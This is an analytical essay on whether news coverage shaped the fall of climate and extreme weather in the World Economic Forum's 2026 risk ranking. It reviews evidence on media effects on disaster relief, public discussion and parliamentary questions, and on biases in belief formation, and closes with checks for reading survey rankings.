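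AXA's result shows that rankings can stay stable. The public kept climate change in first place, perhaps because people named several risks and looked years ahead. A risk can also stay in first place while its lead shrinks. The Eurobarometer question allowed only two answers and asked about "the moment", so that month's news could influence responses much more.

The Forum's 2026 results only partly fit this reading. Extreme weather lost the most ground on the single-choice question and none over the ten-year horizon, as expected if news mainly affects immediate priorities. But respondents rated the severity of each risk separately, so neither a finite pool of attention nor a simple reordering of priorities explains why the two-year scores of every environmental risk also fell.

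## Natural and field experiments on news and government priorities

In studies of public concern, climate coverage changed along with politics and the weather, so researchers had to adjust for both and may have missed other important factors. A better design changes the amount of coverage while the danger stays the same. Two economists did this using the timing of the Olympic Games, and political scientists did it by persuading editors to publish stories in randomly chosen weeks. These studies are the best causal evidence on how news affects politics, but they measured disaster relief and social media posts, not how leaders rate risks.

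### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting extensively but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the American ambassador declared that storm a disaster, and its victims received aid.

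*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) looks for the same pattern in about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading, because worse disasters attract both more reporters and more aid. Officials who have already decided to help may also alert the press. Measuring the effect of coverage therefore required something that changed coverage but had nothing to do with how much help the victims needed.

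Their final sample had 5,212 disasters in 143 countries, more than half of them floods and storms. For each one, they checked whether the major American networks' evening news had covered it from two days before it began to 40 days after. About 10% had been covered. They also recorded whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first US agency to respond, had provided relief, which it did for 19%.

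Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news in two ways. One was whether the Olympics were on, since the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day during the Games. The other, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three items took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

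Both kinds of competing news reduced coverage and relief, after adjustments for country, type of disaster, month and year.

| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points |
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three items | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |

If competing news affects relief only by reducing coverage, the effect of coverage is a simple ratio:

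effect of coverage on relief = change in relief ÷ change in coverage

The unrounded estimates imply that coverage raises the probability of relief by 0.73 using news pressure and by 1.14 using the Olympics. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so these estimates are imprecise. When the researchers used both measures and adjusted for the numbers killed and affected, they got 0.68, with a 95% range of roughly 0.19 to 1.17. Coverage therefore appears to make relief more likely, but its effect could be anything from modest to decisive.

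The estimate also applies only to disasters whose coverage depends on what else is in the news. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief whatever the networks did, while a small landslide would probably receive none even if a network mentioned it. Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points for the average disaster, compared with about 70 points for borderline ones.

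### How many deaths offset bad timing

More deaths also make relief more likely, so Eisensee and Strömberg could calculate how many more people would have to die to make up for bad timing. In their model, the chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of deaths and falls by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure. News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. Two disasters at these extremes have the same chance of relief when:

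0.0442 × ln(deaths at high pressure ÷ deaths at low pressure) = 0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42)

The ratio is 5.6, so a disaster at the busiest time for news would need nearly six times as many deaths as one at the quietest. A disaster during the Olympics would need about three times as many as one on an ordinary day. The 5.6 is uncertain, because the margin of error on the 0.0078 alone allows ratios from about 1, meaning timing makes no difference, to more than 30.

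All these estimates assume that other news affects relief only by crowding out disaster coverage. This would be wrong if disasters at busy news times were milder, but Eisensee and Strömberg found no significant link between competing news and the number of people killed or affected. It would also be wrong if the other events distracted officials. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore dropped the politically contentious Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and the Olympic effect on relief stayed the same. Dropping the third of each year with the highest news pressure hardly changed the estimated effect of coverage but made it much less precise. These checks make distraction an unlikely explanation, though some officials may still have been watching the Olympics instead of handling aid requests.

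Eisensee and Strömberg suggest four ways coverage might lead to relief. Viewers might lobby their representatives, politicians might want good publicity, officials might take coverage as a sign that voters care, or the broadcast itself might make the disaster seem more important. The study can't separate them, but the first three don't require anyone to change their estimate of the damage. The decision to declare a disaster usually fell to the ambassador in the affected country, who presumably knew more about the disaster than American television reported. Coverage therefore seems more likely to have changed the political reward for helping than the ambassador's view of how bad the disaster was.

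The decision was also unusually easy. A declaration allowed the embassy to spend up to $25,000 at the time, although it could lead to much more aid later. Rebuilding a country's coastal defences takes far more money and the agreement of many more people, so a few news reports may have less influence. The media have also changed. In January 2002, 82% of Americans named television as their main source of national and international news, and no single source is likely to be as dominant now.

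Bias in news coverage can carry over into disaster relief. Eisensee and Strömberg found that droughts and food shortages received far less coverage than equally deadly earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, and Fetzer and Garg found a broadly similar pattern in recent world news. Eisensee and Strömberg also found much less coverage of disasters in Africa than of similar ones in Europe. That finding may be out of date, because *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) found no significant bias for or against either continent in newer American coverage.

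### Randomly timed news stories

Researchers can vary news coverage themselves if editors cooperate. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, including climate, immigration and jobs. Two to five outlets then agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each planned an article about it.

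The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly selected one for publication. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. The researchers did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016 and compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in each week.

The number of posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts on average, an increase of 10.4% relative to the whole week's posts. King and colleagues describe this as a 62.7% increase because they compare the week's extra posts with an average day's total. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles.

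This is strong evidence that news affects what people discuss, because the timing of the articles was random. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for users with more and less influence on Twitter. But in looking for well-matched weeks, the researchers usually ended up with periods when they expected little other news, so the effect might be different at busier times. They also combined all 11 policy areas, so the main estimate isn't specific to climate.

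King and colleagues argue that public discussion matters because politicians pay attention to it, but they didn't test whether any politician did. They also didn't ask readers how serious the problems were, so someone who posted about water pollution after reading an article may have been just as worried about it the week before.

A later study did ask readers for their views. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, which describes itself as Germany's largest news portal. They showed volunteers a copy of the site with either a true story or a false version of it, and told them afterwards which they had seen. They ran four experiments, on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, each with 3,000 to 4,500 participants.

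In the crime experiment, 68.5% of those who read in the site's news section that crime had fallen later said that it had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it had risen. This difference of 33 percentage points is very large for a single short item, but reading the item barely changed how safe people felt walking alone in their neighbourhood after dark. In the renewable energy experiment, the story also changed what readers knew, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought Germans must do more to fight climate change.

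The question about safety is the closest either experiment came to measuring perceived danger. The lack of an effect is evidence against the idea that people automatically feel more threatened when they learn a worrying fact. However, the question was about the reader's own neighbourhood, and people may rely more on the news when they judge dangers to the whole country or the world. The climate story is an even weaker test, because it was about a rise in renewable power, which is little guide to how dangerous climate change is. Anand and colleagues also compared true and false stories, whereas the argument about climate rankings is about the number of stories.

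### Whether parliaments follow the news

Politicians' public statements are easier to study than their opinions because parliaments keep records. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues (2016), in *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?*, analysed 97,634 parliamentary questions from Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They sorted the questions and about 246,000 news items into some 20 topics, then tested whether a topic's share of the news in one month predicted its share of questions in the next.

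News coverage had a modest effect on parliamentary questions. When a topic's share of the news was one percentage point higher, its share of questions the following month was 0.126 points higher. An extra point of parliamentary attention was followed by only 0.029 points more news. When the countries were analyzed separately, news had a significant effect on questions in all of them except France.

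The environment made up 1.3% of news items and 3.0% of questions in the countries other than Denmark, which used slightly different categories. Members of parliament therefore gave it a much larger share of their attention than front pages did. If its share of the news had doubled for a month, the model implies that its share of questions would have risen by about 0.17 points. A permanent doubling would have had a larger effect, because attention in parliament partly carries over from earlier months:

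0.126 ÷ (1 − 0.273 − 0.275) × 1.34 ≈ 0.37 percentage points

The values 0.273 and 0.275 measure how far this month's questions follow those from the previous month and the same month a year earlier. The environment's share of questions would then rise from 3.0% to about 3.4%. This is only an illustration, since the model gives an average across topics and the environment may differ.

Vliegenthart and colleagues found that opposition parties responded to news about twice as strongly as governing parties, with effects of 0.134 and 0.067. Journalists often report problems and look for someone to blame, which helps parties that want to criticise the government. When a flood exposes poorly maintained defences, an opposition member can ask the minister why, but a government member who raises it may embarrass their own side. Governing parties also get information from ministries, so they depend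 less on the news.

The gap depends on the type of government, as a separate model in the same paper shows.

| Who asked the questions | Effect of news under a coalition | Effect of news under a single-party government |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 0.104 | 0.157 |
| Governing parties | 0.149 | 0.071 |

In coalitions, governing parties seem to respond to the news at least as strongly as the opposition, perhaps because they use questions to pressure their partners. The claim that the opposition follows the news more closely is therefore weaker than the overall averages suggest. When countries were analysed separately, only Belgium and Spain showed a significant difference between opposition and governing parties.

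These results are weaker causal evidence than the Olympic study, because events can affect both newspapers and parliament. A storm at the end of March may lead the news that week and come up in parliament in April because newspapers can cover it before parliament sits. The model would count this as an effect of the news, even though members might have asked about the storm without the coverage.

### Symbolic and substantive decisions

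Political scientists call parliamentary questions symbolic action because they express concern but rarely change policy directly. Laws and budgets are substantive action. Vliegenthart and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which the media influenced symbolic action more than substantive action, and suggest that on legislation the media may follow politicians instead of leading them.

One reason for the difference is that a member can ask a question within days of a news report, while a new law may take years and has to compete for money and votes. By the time it passes, journalists may have moved on to other subjects. Emergency relief is a substantive action, but it fits this explanation because one official could approve a small sum quickly. A decision's cost and speed may therefore matter more than whether researchers classify it as symbolic or substantive.

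Researchers have reached different conclusions partly because they studied different decisions. Van Aelst and Walgrave (2011), in *Minimal or Massive*, describe a review of 19 studies in which eight found that the media had considerable impact on a political agenda and four found some impact. The agendas studied in this field range from presidents' priorities to public spending. Wilson, in *The Impact of Media Agenda Setting on Local Governments*, compared changes in newspaper coverage with changes in city budgets and found only a limited, long-term relationship.

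Better causal evidence on substantive action comes from comparing newspaper markets with electoral districts. Newspapers write less about a politician whose district overlaps poorly with the area where they sell copies. When officials redraw the districts, a politician's coverage can change for reasons unrelated to their work. Snyder and Strömberg, in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used such changes to study members of the US House of Representatives. They found that coverage affected what voters knew about their representatives, what the representatives did and what policies resulted.

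Newer research extends this to state legislatures. Myers (2025) used the overlap between newspaper markets and districts to study all 49 partisan state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. Stronger local coverage made legislators more moderate, accountable and productive, according to PoliSciData's *Stronger Local News Makes State Legislators More Moderate, Accountable, and Productive*. Auslen's *Statehouse Democracy without the Electoral Connection* found that more media coverage was associated with state policy that followed public opinion more closely.

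These studies measured coverage of politicians, not of dangers such as climate change. A legislator who knows a local reporter is watching may work harder on whatever voters want, whether that is flood defences or lower fuel taxes. Less climate coverage might therefore have little effect on a legislature that reporters still watch closely, and the loss of a local paper could affect climate policy even if national newspapers covered climate as much as before.

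*Bottom Up?*, an analysis of more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators responded to national debates but also engaged with local concerns and regional media. A worldwide count of newspaper articles about climate change is therefore a rough guide to what any particular politician has seen.

### From government priorities to risk scores

Politicians can change what they talk about, what they fund or how dangerous they think a risk is without changing the other two. For example, a transport minister may answer questions about flooded railway lines and then fund better drainage, but still give extreme weather the same severity score as before. The evidence that news influences politicians covers what they talk about and fund. It doesn't cover how they rate dangers, which the experiments on their decision-making didn't test either.

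The GRPS question that asks respondents to name one risk for the coming year comes closest to measuring what is on the agenda. If leaders respond to news coverage when they choose what to raise in parliament, they may also respond to it when they choose a single risk in a survey, though the parliamentary studies can't show how large that effect would be. These studies are much weaker evidence for an effect on severity scores, because a politician can ask about a subject for tactical reasons without thinking it more dangerous.

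Even a strong effect on officials would explain little of the overall decline. Government officials made up 124 of the 1,302 GRPS respondents, or 9.5%. If they had previously named extreme weather as often as everyone else, at 14%, and then all stopped, the total would have fallen by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with the actual six. Most of the decline must have come from other groups, for whom studies of legislators are a poor guide.

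Officials could still influence those groups indirectly. If less news coverage of climate led ministers to talk about it less and delay new rules, executives might conclude that it had become less urgent and rate it lower. Coverage would then affect the ratings of even those executives who never read a newspaper, so asking respondents about their news habits wouldn't reveal this influence. Nobody has measured the whole chain from coverage to government action to executives' ratings.

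The World Economic Forum could test for a direct effect by using the Olympic design. Its survey stays open for about six weeks, so some people answer just after a major sporting event has pushed climate stories out of the news, while others answer after a few days of ordinary news. News about war or tariffs wouldn't work, because it would give respondents a good reason to choose those risks instead of climate. With about 31 responses a day, comparing ten affected days with the rest of the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about five percentage points or more in the share naming extreme weather. To detect a smaller effect, the Forum would need to combine several years of surveys that asked the same question.

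## How to read a climate ranking in a risk survey

Even if such a test showed that news changes respondents' answers, it wouldn't show that they were answering badly, because news carries information. For example, a trade lawyer might read that floods have closed three ports and then rate extreme weather higher than last year. Whether the new rating is better than the old one depends on how the lawyer weighs what newspapers printed and what they left out.

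### When it makes sense to follow the news

A common error is to count repeated reports as separate evidence. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that a region's flood defences will fail within two years, which is odds of 1 to 4. Engineers then publish a warning that is twice as likely to appear if the defences are going to fail as if they aren't. The odds should double to 1 to 2, or 33%. But if four newspapers cover the warning and the respondent doubles the odds for each report, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, even though all four reports rest on the same finding.

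Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, showed experimentally that many people double-count repeated information, which makes their beliefs swing too far. A 2013 version of the paper reports the same error among people who predicted economic growth from real news reports. Someone who double-counts will also become less worried when fewer newspapers repeat a story, even if the evidence behind it hasn't changed.

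People also tend to ignore what they don't see. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid participants to estimate an unknown number from clues between 50 and 150. Each participant received one clue and then saw mainly those on the same side of 100. In one round, a participant with a clue of 130 saw three others, of 130, 150 and 110. The average of these four clues is 130. The two hidden clues had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and including them lowers the average to 110. The true number was 106.

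Some participants corrected fully for the hidden clues, while many answered as if those clues didn't exist. A prompt to think about the hidden clues led most people to correct for them, but seeing other participants' conflicting answers did not. Unlike newspaper readers, these participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them.

A third error is to assume that something isn't dangerous because the news doesn't cover it. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg calls this kind of reasoning the "no news shortcut". It often works, since we would have heard if the Eiffel Tower had collapsed. But in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen because he thought he would have read about it.

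*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out Goldberg's conditions for knowing something from the absence of reports. Some source must cover the subject, reliably discover and publish the facts, and have had time to do so. The reader must have seen no report, and must be someone who would have seen one if it existed. In the paper's example of these conditions not being met, a white worker in 1980s Detroit dismisses a colleague's account of police mistreating Black drivers because the local papers haven't mentioned it.

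How much silence should reassure a reader depends on how often newspapers report the thing in question. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that a distant region did or didn't have a deadly heatwave this summer. If newspapers report 90% of such heatwaves and never invent one, hearing nothing should lower the probability to:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If news outlets report only 10% of events, seeing no story should lower a reader's estimate that one occurred from 50% to just 47%. Foreign heatwaves are probably closer to this case, since Fetzer and Garg found no robust rise in foreign coverage after extreme temperatures. A GRPS respondent who saw few stories about heat in 2025 therefore had little reason to conclude that there had been less of it.

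### How a ranking could feed on itself

These errors can also spread between people. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process. When people voice a belief, they bring it to the minds of others, who then find it more plausible and voice it too. Suppose two residents say a canal is contaminated. A third doubts it but agrees in public to avoid seeming callous. A fourth hears three people agree and becomes genuinely alarmed.

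Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal in New York State, where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste before the area became a neighbourhood. Frightening press reports in 1978 led to protests, evacuations and, in 1980, a federal law to clean up waste sites. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems. They thought no one had proved that the contamination ever posed a significant risk to anyone. If they were right, a cascade kept hazardous waste at the top of a public ranking for years.

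Joining a cascade can be rational, because someone who knows little about a danger can learn from others. Cascades can also do good. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a case where global warming is serious but people who say so are treated as fanatics. Many would keep quiet, and a campaign could help them speak up. But people can also begin to doubt their own view when they hear it less often, so an executive whose colleagues stop mentioning climate might rate it lower.

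A published risk ranking could feed a cascade in either direction. News outlets and governments report the Forum's results, as in Outlook Business' *Extreme Weather Still Among Biggest Long-Term Threat, Says Report* and Thailand's Ministry of Natural Resources and Environment's *Global Risks 2026* (2026). Members of the Forum's network may see the ranking before they answer the next survey in August. They could take it as new evidence of what well-informed people think, although their own and their colleagues' answers are part of it.

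If each point that a risk loses in one year's published result costs it another k points the next year, and k is below 1, an initial loss of one point eventually becomes:

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

With k at 0.2, a six-point fall would grow to 7.5 points. With k at 0.5, it would grow to 12.

Nobody seems to have measured k for the GRPS. The nearest evidence comes from university rankings. In *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, Bowman and Bastedo (2010) studied 197 universities in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* rankings from 2004 to 2006. Academics' opinions made up 40% of a university's score, so the researchers could test whether its overall rank in one year affected its reputation the next year, after controlling for its earlier reputation.

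The first ranking seems to have affected universities' reputations. A university one standard deviation higher overall in 2004 had a reputation 0.35 standard deviations higher in 2005 and 0.20 higher in 2006. But the 2005 ranking had no detectable effect on reputations in 2006. Bowman and Bastedo attribute the early effect to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust too little. Academics may also have learned something from the ranking, since it included citations and staffing. In *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, Bastedo and Bowman (2010) likewise found that published rankings affected how American university administrators later rated other institutions.

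If new rankings influence people more than familiar ones, the GRPS may now have little effect on its own respondents, because the 2026 report was the 21st edition. The Forum could test this by showing last year's list to a random half of respondents before they answer.

### Sunstein on availability and climate change

Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, argues that people tend to neglect climate change because its worst harms lie in the future and few vivid examples come to mind. A hurricane that people connect with warming can change this. He thinks availability helps explain why Europeans worried more about climate change than Americans did, but admits he can't establish this hypothesis.

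Cost is the other half of Sunstein's explanation. In the late 1990s, 59% of Americans supported the Kyoto treaty to limit greenhouse gases. But 52% said they would not support it if it cost the average household an extra $50 a month, and only 11% would support it at $100 or more. He argues that people weigh a danger against the price of preventing it, and that availability affects only how they judge the danger.

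The GRPS results fit the availability part of this argument poorly. If distant harms are hard to bring to mind, climate should rank lower over ten years than over two, but respondents rank it higher. A respondent can rate extreme weather 7 out of 7 without agreeing to pay for anything, which may explain the mismatch. A high ranking is therefore weak evidence of support for expensive policies.

A more general objection is that availability itself depends on cultural values. In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that these values explain people's fears better than mental shortcuts do. On this view, two people can read the same story about a flood, and only the one already inclined to worry about the environment will become more worried. The dispute mattered in practice because Sunstein wanted to give politically insulated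 expert agencies more power over risk regulation (Cultural Cognition Project, 2016).

In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural differences result from people's limited reasoning and the influence of those around them. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that values also pervade experts' assessments of risk. If so, surveying experts doesn't remove the influence of values from a risk ranking.

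The two sides are closer on climate than this exchange suggests. In his climate paper, Sunstein already accepts that people who favour environmental protection more readily recall cases where neglecting the environment did harm. There is also some evidence that politics affects estimates of climate risk. In *The Perception and Valuation of the Risks of Climate Change*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005) found that people who predicted a victory for George W. Bush also predicted smaller temperature increases. A fall in media coverage could therefore change some respondents' answers to a risk survey but not others', so an average might hide most of the effect.

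### How well past rankings anticipated events

A ranking that follows the news might still be useful if it predicts what happens next, as the Forum's rankings sometimes have. The January 2008 report ranked a collapse in asset prices first, eight months before the bank Lehman Brothers failed. Trouble among American mortgage lenders had been in the news since 2007, so attention to the news may have improved the ranking.

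Armed conflict came first in the tally for 2025, a year in which Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war and India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes. The answer was correct but easy to get right, because wars in Ukraine and Gaza were already under way when respondents chose it.

In the same survey, respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation only ninth for severity over two years. Within months the United States had imposed tariffs on most of its trading partners, and a year later respondents ranked the risk first. But in the original survey they had also ranked it third among the likeliest crises of 2025, according to the World Economic Forum. A reader who checked only the severity list would conclude that respondents had not seen the trade conflict coming.

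The climate answers are even harder to judge, because the Forum doesn't define a "material crisis on a global scale". Extreme weather came second in the tally for 2025, and that year had deadly heat and large insured losses, but whether this amounted to such a crisis is a matter of opinion.

Forecasts with probabilities avoid much of this difficulty. Analysts often use the Brier score, which for a single forecast is:

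(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose forecasters are asked ten questions, each about whether a different flood above a stated size will happen, and four of the floods happen. Someone who gave each a 40% chance averages 0.24, while someone who gave each 10% averages 0.33. This method doesn't work for a severity score of 5.2, because that score contains no probability. If the disaster doesn't happen, the respondent may still have been right about how bad it would have been.

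Another problem is that a ranking records only the order of the risks. Someone who thinks every risk on the list is trivial and someone who expects several catastrophes could give the same ranking. Even if the order were perfect, a government couldn't work out from it alone how much to spend on any of the risks.

### Six checks on the 2026 result

The survey can't be scored like a forecast, but these checks can help readers judge a change in its ranking.

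| Check | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Question and horizon | Did people name one risk or rate them all, and over what period? |
| Score as well as rank | Did climate's own score change, or did other risks overtake it? |
| List and sample | Did the organisers change the risks or reach different people? |
| Events and coverage | What happened, and what was in the news, while people were answering? |
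| Other surveys | Did different respondents move the same way on similar questions? |
| Independent measures | What do scientific assessments, loss data and scored forecasts show? |

Even the Forum's staff can mix up the survey's questions. Buckup writes that respondents put geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict at the top of the two-year outlook. Those were the top two in the tally for 2026, but on the two-year list armed conflict came fifth, one place below extreme weather. His readers would wrongly think that war had overtaken climate on the two-year list too. Extreme weather fell on both short-term lists but stayed first over ten years.

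The two-year severity scores of the environmental risks also fell, which the World Economic Forum calls an absolute shift. Buckup's statement that the new ranking "does not reflect a downgrading of environmental risk itself" is therefore true only if "risk" means the physical danger.

Changes to the list can't explain this, because the climate items kept the same names and definitions. The many new respondents might explain part of it, but nobody outside the Forum can tell how those who answered both surveys changed their scores.

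Respondents answered during a trade conflict and a dip in climate coverage, whereas the previous survey had coincided with the Florida hurricanes. Climate's fall in the ranking is consistent with a news effect, but the timing doesn't distinguish that effect from those of the tariffs and the storms.

Other surveys suggest a change in urgency more than a general loss of concern. Climate still ranked high in both the United Nations and AXA surveys of 2026. Both reports came out at least eight months after the Forum's and asked different questions, so they can't confirm its two-year result. But they make it less likely that leaders and experts have stopped seeing climate as a major danger.

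Independent measures matter most for anyone who wants to know about the danger itself. Buckup cites annual insured losses of more than $100 billion and about $500 billion of losses from extreme weather in Europe. The second figure comes without a period, so readers can't compare it with the first. Loss data also need adjusting before they show anything about the weather, because:

annual loss = number of events × value of property hit × share destroyed

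If ten storms a year each hit property worth $20 billion and destroy 5% of it, the annual loss is $10 billion. If people build twice as much in the storms' path, the loss doubles to $20 billion with the same storms. Insured losses also depend on how many owners have insurance.

### Perceived risks beside the data

Staff at Zurich Insurance tried this kind of comparison for several risks on the Forum's list. *Misperceptions of Risk* (Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach, 2024) argues that respondents' perceptions sometimes change faster than the data and sometimes more slowly. Its first example is the fall of infectious disease after the pandemic. The version that the Forum published, Iannuzzi Zubler's *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience*, also includes this example.

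They thought respondents had also neglected weapons of mass destruction. More countries had acquired nuclear weapons, and the most heavily armed had failed to renew treaties limiting their arsenals, yet the risk had "almost fallen off the radar". This illustrates the no-news error, since a treaty that quietly lapses produces far fewer headlines than a war.

Their account of climate is less clear. They first suggest that perceptions of climate change and extreme weather may have moved faster than the data, but then conclude that perceptions have risen to catch up with the data. Their details are more helpful. Tropical cyclones had not become much more frequent, but their impact had grown, and rising property values had increased the losses. Climate scientists were more confident about longer spells of heat than about storms. A single score for "extreme weather" covers both heat and storms,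 so it can't reflect these differences.

Their measure of epidemic risk also has a weakness. It comes from a European Commission index that includes each country's vulnerability and capacity to cope, which usually change slowly. The index would stay fairly flat even if a dangerous new virus had just appeared, so its stability over time doesn't prove that respondents were wrong to change their minds.

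Zurich also has its own interests here. The article recommends the company's risk-data tool, and Zurich's Peter Giger sits on the report's advisory board, according to the World Economic Forum. The comparison could still be right, and an insurer has good reasons to care about the difference between perceived and actual losses. But in a stronger test, researchers would choose the measures for all 33 risks before seeing the survey results, so that they couldn't pick the cases that best suited an argument.

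None of these measures suggests that physical climate risk fell along with its two-year score in the 2026 survey. A reader may conclude that the people the Forum surveyed gave environmental dangers less priority in the near term but still considered them the worst dangers of the next decade. Finding out whether floods or heatwaves are becoming more likely in a particular place requires climate observations and models.

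### Why the surveys are still worth having

Buckup makes a similar distinction between attention and danger, and argues that leaders should plan for the short and long term at once. Flood defences take years to build, so a government that waits for flooding to top a two-year list will start too late. This advice is sound whatever caused the ranking to change, and it implies that a country shouldn't set its climate budget by the ranking.

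These surveys are most useful as a record of what influential people are paying attention to. A company that sells flood barriers needs to know how likely floods are, but also whether ministers and executives are likely to buy barriers soon. If those buyers have become preoccupied with tariffs, sales may fall even as the danger grows. A ranking that is wrong about the danger can therefore still help the company predict demand.

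Surveys may also reveal opinions that people wouldn't express in public. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish between what a person privately thinks about a risk and what they say to protect their reputation. An executive might praise climate targets in a speech or avoid mentioning them, depending on the audience. The Forum publishes group results without names, so respondents have less reason to pretend.

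It is less clear how well attention predicts spending. CarbonCopy's *Climate Risks Slips Down the Short-term Global Risks as Geopolitical Tensions Rise* (2026) reports a warning that the shift could slow climate finance and support for vulnerable countries. But Buckup writes that organisations in many sectors are investing more in climate resilience despite the lower ranking, and values the adaptation market at more than $1 trillion. Both could be right if companies are protecting their own factories while governments cut aid.

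The Forum could test how well the surveys predict spending more easily than how accurately they measure danger. It could ask respondents what their organisations plan to spend on each risk over the next two years, then ask later what they spent. If severity scores predicted spending better than the previous year's budgets did, investors and officials would have a good reason to follow the ranking, even in years when the news had distorted it.
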